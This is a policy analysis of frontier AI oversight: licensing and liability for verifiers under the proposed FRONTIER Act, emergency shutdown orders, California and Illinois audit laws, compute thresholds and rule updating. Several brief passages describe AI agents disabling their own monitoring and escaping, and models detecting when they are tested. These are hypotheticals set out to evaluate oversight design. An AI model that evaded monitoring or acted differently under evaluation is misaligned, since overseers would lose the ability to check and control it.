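Commerce must revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier misleads it, departs seriously from its approved plan, loses its independence from the AI industry or uses obsolete methods. It must also revoke the licence if a model the verifier passed turns out to have inadequate precautions, unless the verifier shows that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction, and that the precautions were inadequate because the developer failed to make that correction.

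For example, a verifier might have warned that a developer's agents could switch off their own monitoring, and recommended moving it to a separate system. If the developer did nothing and the agents escaped, the verifier would keep its licence. But if the agents could have disabled the separate system too, the verifier would lose its licence even though it had spotted the danger.

A verifier could protect itself from blame by reporting every weakness it can think of. A report with 300 warnings would cover almost any later failure, but officials would have little idea which warnings to worry about. The requirement to recommend an adequate correction for each fault makes this tactic harder, though the verifier may just recommend the most expensive correction.

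The opposite temptation is to keep a client happy. Suppose a verifier has two equally profitable clients, and reporting a serious fault carries a 30% chance of losing one of them. If it stays silent and Commerce finds out, it loses its licence and both clients. Silence is more profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below 15%. If developers couldn't replace their verifiers, reporting the fault would cost the verifier nothing, and even a small chance of discovery would deter silence.

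Fathom, an advocate of independent verification, praises the bill for setting one public standard, letting competing verifiers improve their methods, and revoking the licenses of those whose work fails in practice. Revocation can come before a catastrophe because Commerce can order a fresh assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, much as engineers repeated the auditors' measurements in Gujarat. The strength of the threat therefore depends on Commerce's willingness to order these checks, and the bill doesn't require a minimum number.

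The bill lets victims of a catastrophe sue the verifier that passed the model only for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. If a verifier knowingly hid a fault and a cyberattack then did $10 billion in damage without injuring anyone, the victims could recover nothing from the verifier. There is a reason for some protection, since few small research groups would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But protecting a verifier that lied is harder to justify, because honest verifiers don't need that protection.

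### Who chooses the verifier and who pays it

Under section 5 the developer "retains" its verifier, so the developer chooses it. The section sets no terms for payment. The bill has stricter rules for the yearly audit, although the auditor has less to decide than the verifier. A developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on what it finds. For verifiers, Commerce would have to write its own conflict-of-interest rules and make applicants demonstrate their independence from the AI industry. Officials would need to decide how a body that depends on developers' fees could demonstrate that independence.

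Banning fees that depend on the result wouldn't stop a developer from hiring a different verifier next year. Rif Saurous, a staff member at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters. This pressure can't come only from fees, because METR took no payment for its autumn study of Anthropic's research. Evaluators also need access, which a company can refuse if it disliked their last report.

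The FRONTIER Act would relieve some of this pressure, because a developer couldn't legally withhold records from the verifier it had hired. The developer could still look for a more lenient verifier when the contract ended. Commerce could use its rule-making power to require long contracts that developers can't cut short, but assigning verifiers to developers would solve the problem more directly.

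### Emergency orders from the Commerce Department

Section 8 gives the power to stop a model to the Secretary of Commerce, not to verifiers. This emergency power covers development and internal use as well as release. An emergency order also covers modified versions of the model and, unless it provides otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs.

The Secretary can first issue a provisional order without a completed technical assessment. He must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip both if the danger is too imminent to wait. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold one and decide. At the hearing, Commerce must show its evidence and bears the burden of proof, although the Secretary can pick the hearing officer. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The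 Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days. He can renew the final order if he makes a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except for claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The developer in the earlier examples, whose new model earns $12.9 million a day, could lose about $580 million before any judge considered whether the danger was real. A federal court in Washington, D.C. could then overturn the final order only if it was unlawful or unreasonable. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the case would go to a judge before any suspension.

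In return, the bill gives developers some protections. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, state what would end them, and notify Congress of any emergency order within three days. The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would have mattered in June, when Anthropic received a letter about Claude Fable 5 that gave no details. But an administration might avoid the procedure by citing another reason for a restriction, such as ordinary export policy.

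### Compulsory audits in Illinois and a voluntary credential in California

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits of developers from 2028 and does not depend on a federal licensing system. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors but do not require developers to use them.

Under AB 1405, anyone who sells or conducts audits of an AI company's compliance with California law must register with the state from 1 January 2029, according to Mondaq. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years and may not check their own earlier work. They may not take on an audit if a financial, business or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company can't work on the audit for 12 months. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from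 the register.

The registration rule covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. It probably wouldn't cover a study of what a model can do, such as METR's work on the speed of research at Anthropic. Licensed accountants in good standing automatically count as meeting some of the independence and reporting requirements. They have long experience with such rules, but an accounting licence doesn't show that they can judge whether a sandbox is secure.

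SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for verifiers with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. To avoid duplicated work, the state must let companies reuse earlier audits done under similar standards, after a check for gaps. This saves money, but many standard audits cover management and computer security, so a company could pass one without anybody testing its model for dangerous abilities.

A developer might want such an audit for its effect in court. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that the developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear, but suggests that a court may treat the audit as evidence in the developer's favour, though the developer could still lose. An audit that found serious faults could presumably help the plaintiff.

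This is much weaker than immunity, and safer for the public. In the liability example, if an audit raised the developer's chance of escaping a suit from 50% to 60%, the safety measure would save the developer $40 million a year instead of $50 million, so the developer would keep most of its reason to be careful. But a modest advantage in court may not persuade many companies to pay for an audit and risk a bad result.

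Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the industry shouldn't "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But the companies still choose who evaluates them. Bauer-Kahan has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate and that this can create a conflict of interest, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports.

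### Newsom's order and the November report

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines under the two laws forward by about a year. State officials must publish the criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027. Summaries of the order differ on when the register of auditors must open. Mondaq gives 1 May 2027 in one place and 1 December 2027 in another. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 1 December for key work on the register, so December seems more likely. Either date leaves auditors at least a year to register before the legal duty begins.

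The order also asked for advice on stronger laws, including whether verifiers should work in developers' offices and whether they should check the documents SB 53 requires. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November. It recommends that the state set minimum standards and that licensed verifiers turn those standards into tests, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu Agency reporting. Verifiers would assess developers continuously and give the state their unredacted findings. Random Lengths News, which carried the governor's announcement, adds that the testing would cover training and development as well as deployment.

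The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or technical skill. CalMatters reports that the panel also wants California to consider having the state assign evaluations to verifiers, instead of letting AI companies hire them. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four outside experts, had proposed a market in which developers choose their verifiers. Assignment would remove the incentive Saurous described for verifiers to please their clients, so it may be the most important of the report's suggestions about verifiers. It is also one of the more tentative, since the panel only asks the state to consider it.

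Another recommendation would add a surcharge to the fees AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. If audits are compulsory, the surcharge will hardly matter to a company with billions in revenue. But while audits remain voluntary, it would tax companies for doing something the state wants them to do.

The report's shutdown power resembles the federal one. Officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once it had passed. The main difference is that a Californian developer could ask a judge to suspend the order immediately, while under the FRONTIER Act it might have to wait 45 days. The Californian version therefore protects developers better against a mistaken or vindictive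 order. A judge who suspended a justified order could let a disaster happen, but judges would see the state's evidence before deciding.

None of this is binding. The legislature, due back in Sacramento on 7 December, would have to pass it. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, said he would move quickly to make "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" law, according to CalMatters.

### Too few people to do the work

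All these schemes need people who can find dangerous faults in frontier models, and such people are scarce. If five developers had to hire verifiers under the FRONTIER Act and each needed a team of 20, they would need 100 specialists, nearly as many as the UK AI Security Institute's whole technical staff in the figures given earlier. METR already has commitments at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Independence rules would shrink the pool further, because many people with the right experience have recently worked for a developer.

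A shortage could also make the threat of revocation less credible. If three verifiers each served two developers, revoking one licence would leave two developers without a verifier, and the remaining verifiers would have to take on 50% more work. Officials might therefore prefer to overlook a bad report. Developers could also blame a late or shallow assessment on the verifier's lack of staff.

The FRONTIER Act tries to ease the problem by letting verifiers subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for the whole. A large firm could then handle the contract and interviews and pay a small laboratory to test the model. The bill's protection from lawsuits should also attract more applicants. The bill orders the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. It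 also delays the duty until a verifier has room for a client, so that developers aren't legally required to do the impossible, but one verifier with room for one client would be enough to start the time limit running for every very large developer.

Even with these measures, it would be sensible to start with the few companies whose models are most dangerous. The high spending threshold more or less does this. Paying well for the work, perhaps from a levy, would bring in more people, but training them takes years.

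### The rewriting of the federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the House referred it the same day to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte, a Republican, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said outside audits had support from both the large developers and safety advocates.

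The bill's treatment of state law has less support. As introduced, it would stop states from enforcing new duties on developers to make safety disclosures, undergo outside audits and report incidents. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The text gives no later date for this change, so the state rules could become unenforceable as soon as the bill became law. The federal audit would not start until a year later, and the first verifier's report might take another year and a half.

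Trahan, a Democrat, has since been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Politico's reporting as summarised by Lau and colleagues. The new version would spare stricter state laws, widen incident reporting, and add disclosures and audits for companies that use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. If the bill hasn't passed by then, someone will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

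Under the rewritten version, Illinois could probably keep its yearly audits, and California could adopt its panel's recommendations. A developer in San Francisco might need both a federally licensed verifier that it chose and a Californian one that the state assigned. The state's verifier could catch problems that the developer's chosen verifier was reluctant to report. But both teams would have to come from the same small pool of specialists unless each government accepted some of the other's work.

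## Keeping rules current as AI changes

If Congress passes some version of the FRONTIER Act, officials will write its rules with one generation of AI in mind and apply them to later ones. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, changing the technology is slow and expensive because companies and customers depend on it. For example, a few rules could have steered the development of the car in 1900, but hardly anyone foresaw smog, and by the time people knew about it in 1960, they had built whole suburbs that were hard to live in without driving.

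Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised governments to favour decisions that they could easily correct later. A regulator can easily undo a decision to let a developer offer a model over the internet, but not a decision to let it publish the weights. The rules themselves should also be easy to correct, since some of them will turn out to be wrong.

### How far AI can move before a rule takes effect

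The bill before the US House of Representatives would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first licence. Even if Commerce licensed a verifier on the day the rules came out, developers could wait until about 18 months after the bill became law to hire one.

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double 4.5 times in eighteen months, an increase of about 23-fold. If the best model could do two days of work when the bill passed, its successor could do about nine weeks of work by the time the duty began. The table also shows METR's slower estimate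 for 2019 to 2025, a doubling about every seven months.

| Time since the bill became law | Stage | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Commerce finishes its rules on time | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| 18 months | Deadline for hiring a verifier, if Commerce licenses one at once | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| 24 months | The same deadline, if the first licence takes six months | 64-fold | 11-fold |
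| 30 months | First verifier's report in that case | 181-fold | 20-fold |

The calculation is a rough guide to how much the models could change while officials prepare to supervise them. A model that can do tasks 23 times as long isn't 23 times as dangerous, and some dangers depend on things other than task length, such as whether a user can get hold of a virus. METR's tasks are mostly software work with a clear right answer, and a model that succeeds half the time is less useful than one that nearly always succeeds. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't yet check whether the trend would continue to nine weeks.

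The delay could easily be longer. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, ordered regulators to write hundreds of rules. By July 2013, they had missed 172 of the 279 deadlines that had passed, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give the Homeland Security Department only 90 days to write its rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That would save three months, less than one doubling, and leave less time to hear from people who might spot a mistake.

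### What a rule can fix

How quickly a rule goes out of date depends on what it controls. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguished rules that prescribe a method or equipment, rules that require a result, and rules that make a company plan for its risks. Lawmakers can also state a broad principle and leave companies to work out what it requires.

| What the rule fixes | AI example | How it ages |
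|---|---|---|
| A design | Developers must train models on human ratings of their answers | Badly, once someone finds a better method |
| A performance level | A model must resist 99% of jailbreak attempts in an official test | The test wears out, and 99% may become too low |
| A management process | A developer must assess its risks, write down its precautions and review them every year | Slowly, but the company may only go through the motions |
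| A principle | Models must be "safe and secure" | Hardly at all, but it gives little guidance |

Training on human ratings has been a standard way to teach models to refuse harmful requests. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues cited research suggesting that changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally might work better. A law that required the older method would have made developers keep paying for it and given them less reason to look for a better one.

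A performance rule lets developers choose their own method, but it needs a test that stays hard. Developers can train on the test questions, attackers invent new jailbreaks, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. The required level can also go out of date. Resisting 99% of jailbreak attempts may be enough for a model that can write a fraudulent email, but far too little for one that can hack a power company.

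Coglianese and Lazer recommended management rules for industries where companies differ too much for a single design and the regulator can't easily measure the result. Frontier AI fits both conditions. Under such rules, a developer that discovers a new danger can change its precautions the same week, without waiting for an agency. Illinois will require large developers to update their safety frameworks every year from 2028, according to Mondaq. Some evidence suggests that this kind of rule works. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear found that American factories' releases of toxic chemicals fell further in states that made them plan reductions than in states that didn't. But it is harder to tell a good plan from a vague one in AI, because a developer can't count the catastrophes it has prevented the way a factory can count the chemicals it releases.

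Schuett and colleagues illustrate the choice between rules and principles with driving. A 70-mile-an-hour limit is easy to obey and enforce, but 70 is too fast in fog. An order to drive at a reasonable speed covers fog too, but drivers and police may disagree about what is reasonable. The paper recommends starting with principles for most AI requirements, closely supervising how developers apply them, and turning the principles into rules as good practice emerges. A few requirements, such as the list of facts to report about each model, could be precise from the start.

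American nuclear regulation began with detailed rules and moved towards principles, as Schuett and colleagues note, probably because regulators had learned to estimate the risk of a whole plant and no longer had to prescribe every part. AI regulators don't have that ability yet, so starting with principles is riskier for them. Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better early on if regulators turn out to be poor judges of a developer's practices, or if developers can't cope with legal uncertainty. Poor judgement by regulators is the more serious problem, because an agency with few experts could check whether a company had followed a precise rule but might accept any confident explanation of why a system was "safe and secure".

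Rules about deadlines and procedures rarely become outdated as AI changes. A duty to report a loss of control within 72 hours, for example, applies in the same way whatever the model can do. Legislators can safely put such duties in a statute and leave the technical tests to documents that an agency can replace quickly.

### Thresholds based on training computation

A law also has to define which models it covers, and most frontier AI laws do this by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of weights times the number of words or word fragments in the training data. A model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion fragments of training data takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the American threshold of 10^26. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of that, 10^25, and presumes that a model above it poses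 "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for the developer.

Mondaq reported in July 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations of training compute, but that unnamed analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The research group Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above the European threshold by June 2025. Most models that cross a fixed threshold in later years won't be among the most capable of their time, so an agency whose staff doesn't grow will have less time for the few that are.

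A threshold could instead rise with the size of the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest run would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But developers often keep their computing figures secret, so a company might not know whether its planned model would be covered.

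A fixed threshold can also cover too few models, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. Epoch AI researchers estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, it falls to a tenth in about 27 months; across the full range, that takes 17 to 47 months. A developer could then match a model that once took 10^26 operations with only 10^25, and the American laws wouldn't cover the new model.

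Training thresholds also miss the computation a model uses after training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1, a model that OpenAI introduced in September 2024 and trained to reason before answering. It did better when it had more time to think, which takes more computation. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Developers can also run dozens or hundreds of small models together without any of them crossing the threshold.

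Even the total computation used to train a model is hard to define. Developers once spent about 1% of it on refining the model after the initial training, but observers put the share at 10% to 20% by 2025. The FRONTIER Act counts this refinement but doesn't specify whether developers must also count failed runs, or the computation another model used to write training data. A developer close to the threshold has a reason to choose the answer that keeps it below. States with the same threshold could also answer these questions differently, so one state's law could cover a model that another's doesn't.

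Still, computation has an advantage over tests of dangerous abilities, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, a law that applied only to models with known dangers would also give developers a reason not to look for dangers. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend using computation as a first filter to decide which models need a closer look, but not using it alone to decide what precautions a model needs.

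### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball, a policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would rather have the law apply to companies. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They expect the list of such companies to change more slowly than the list of leading models, and think officials who aren't AI specialists can follow spending more easily than training methods. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier companies.

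They compare AI developers with banks and drug companies. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate the drug. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. An AI developer is more like a bank. It might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its monitoring, and no test of a model would reveal either. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and the other is much weaker but has been trained on secret data about them. A law that regulates each model separately might not cover the risk of combining them.

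A company-based law also doesn't need to define a "new" model. Developers constantly retrain models, combine them and connect them to other software, and a model-based law has to specify which of these changes require a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found. Between these reports, it would also disclose major decisions, whether or not they involved a new model.

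A developer might try to avoid the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, so the FRONTIER Act adds up the revenue and spending of affiliated companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that few frontier companies could hide such a scheme.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good solution for dangerous models from smaller companies. Rising efficiency weakens a spending threshold just as it weakens a computing threshold. If the cost of matching a given model falls from $1 billion to $100 million, a company can do it while remaining far too small for the law to cover. Strict controls on who may own a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that frontier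 companies would still need special supervision because they would face new dangers first.

The American bills mix the two approaches, and some combinations leave gaps. The FRONTIER Act's duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor depend on a developer's revenue as well as its computing and spending. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would escape both duties, however capable its internal models were, though it would still have to report serious incidents.

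The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if an operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A system launched in January could therefore earn billions before the law covered it the following January. By then its developer would probably have replaced it, and if officials treated the replacement as a new system, the wait would start again. A test based only on the company's spending would close the gaps in both bills.

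### Whether planned reviews happen

The FRONTIER Act has several provisions for keeping its rules up to date. Their most important difference is what happens when officials do nothing.

| Provision | Timetable | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for safety frameworks | Review every year | The old rules continue |
| Computing, revenue and spending thresholds | Review every two years | The old thresholds continue |
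| Verifier's licence | Revocation when its methods become obsolete | The verifier keeps its licence |
| Emergency orders | Provisional orders lapse after at most 45 days, final ones after 90 | The order ends |
| The Act itself | No expiry date | The Act continues |

The bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. Yet it requires them to set each threshold at the level that best captures the models and developers that pose a catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in efficiency. If a model that once took 10^26 operations later takes 10^25, that requirement would call for a lower threshold, which only Congress could set. The restriction protects small companies from an agency that wants to expand its powers. But the European Commission can change the EU's threshold in either direction and can also designate individual models below it. Congress could let officials make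 a limited reduction, for example to no less than a tenth of the original threshold, if they have evidence that models below the current threshold are dangerous.

Legal duties to review rules have a mixed record. Since 1977 the US Environmental Protection Agency has had to review its main air quality standards every five years. Yet it left its 1978 standard for lead unchanged until 2008, when it cut the limit to a tenth after an environmental group won a court order for a review. In *Reexamining Regulations* (2007), the Government Accountability Office found that nine agencies had completed more than 1,300 reviews between 2001 and 2006, and that reviews the agencies chose to carry out led to changes more often than those required by law. This doesn't prove that compulsory reviews are useless, because the agencies may have chosen rules they already suspected were out of date, but it suggests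 that officials can meet a review duty without changing much.

An expiry date puts more pressure on officials because the rule disappears if they don't act, but a rule that people still need can disappear this way too. Federal inspectors checked whether chemical plants were secure against terrorists, under a programme that Congress had to renew. In July 2023 Congress let it expire, and the inspectors lost their authority over about 3,200 plants. Politicians can also use an approaching expiry date to win concessions on other issues. In 2017 the law creating the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, was about to expire while legislators fought over property taxes and transgender people's use of toilets. The governor had to call a special session to save the board.

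Expiry dates are therefore safer for detailed technical rules than for an agency's basic powers. A rule requiring a jailbreak test could lapse after 18 months unless the agency adopted it again, while the developer's duty to prevent misuse would continue. The bill's emergency orders already work similarly.

Another way to keep methods current is to threaten verifiers with losing their licences if their methods become obsolete, which leaves updating to the people who test models every day. But Commerce officials have to notice when methods are obsolete, and they may hesitate to revoke a licence while verifiers are scarce. They would find it easier to issue a warning with a deadline for new methods.

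Lawmakers can also limit how long a federal law blocks states from setting their own rules. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules for three years, but the bill as introduced set no time limit. Representative Trahan's rewritten version would leave stricter state laws in force, though its full text was still unpublished in late November according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under that version, a state could respond to a new danger while Congress was still debating it, but developers would have more rules to follow.

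### Predictable law and room for influence

A company that starts building a data centre in 2027 may not train a model there until 2029, and it wants to know which rules will apply. The FRONTIER Act gives some protection, because a new threshold applies only to later duties and can take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule is published. This also makes outdated thresholds slower to replace. If a threshold becomes outdated just after a review, officials may not look at it again for two years, and any change then has to wait another 180 days. Replacing it could therefore take 30 months, plus the time needed to write the new rule.

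Developers already face unpredictable law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any federal AI law uncertain, with Democrats controlling the new Congress and a Republican in the White House. A fixed statute would look stable until a disaster made Congress rewrite it in a hurry. A company can probably plan better around an agency that changes its rules on a known timetable, even if it can't predict every change.

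Every change to the rules also gives companies a chance to weaken them, and broad principles make it easier for an official to favour one company without openly breaking a rule. The bill would make Commerce publish its reasons after each threshold review, even when it changes nothing. It doesn't require the same for the yearly review of the safety framework rules, so officials could leave an outdated rule in place without explaining why. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that requires published reasons for the yearly review too.

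The agency could make ordinary rule changes on one fixed date a year and keep a faster procedure for replacing a test that developers have learned to beat. Changes made through the faster procedure could expire after six months unless the agency had put them through public comment. This would let the agency act quickly without allowing a private agreement with a developer to become permanent.
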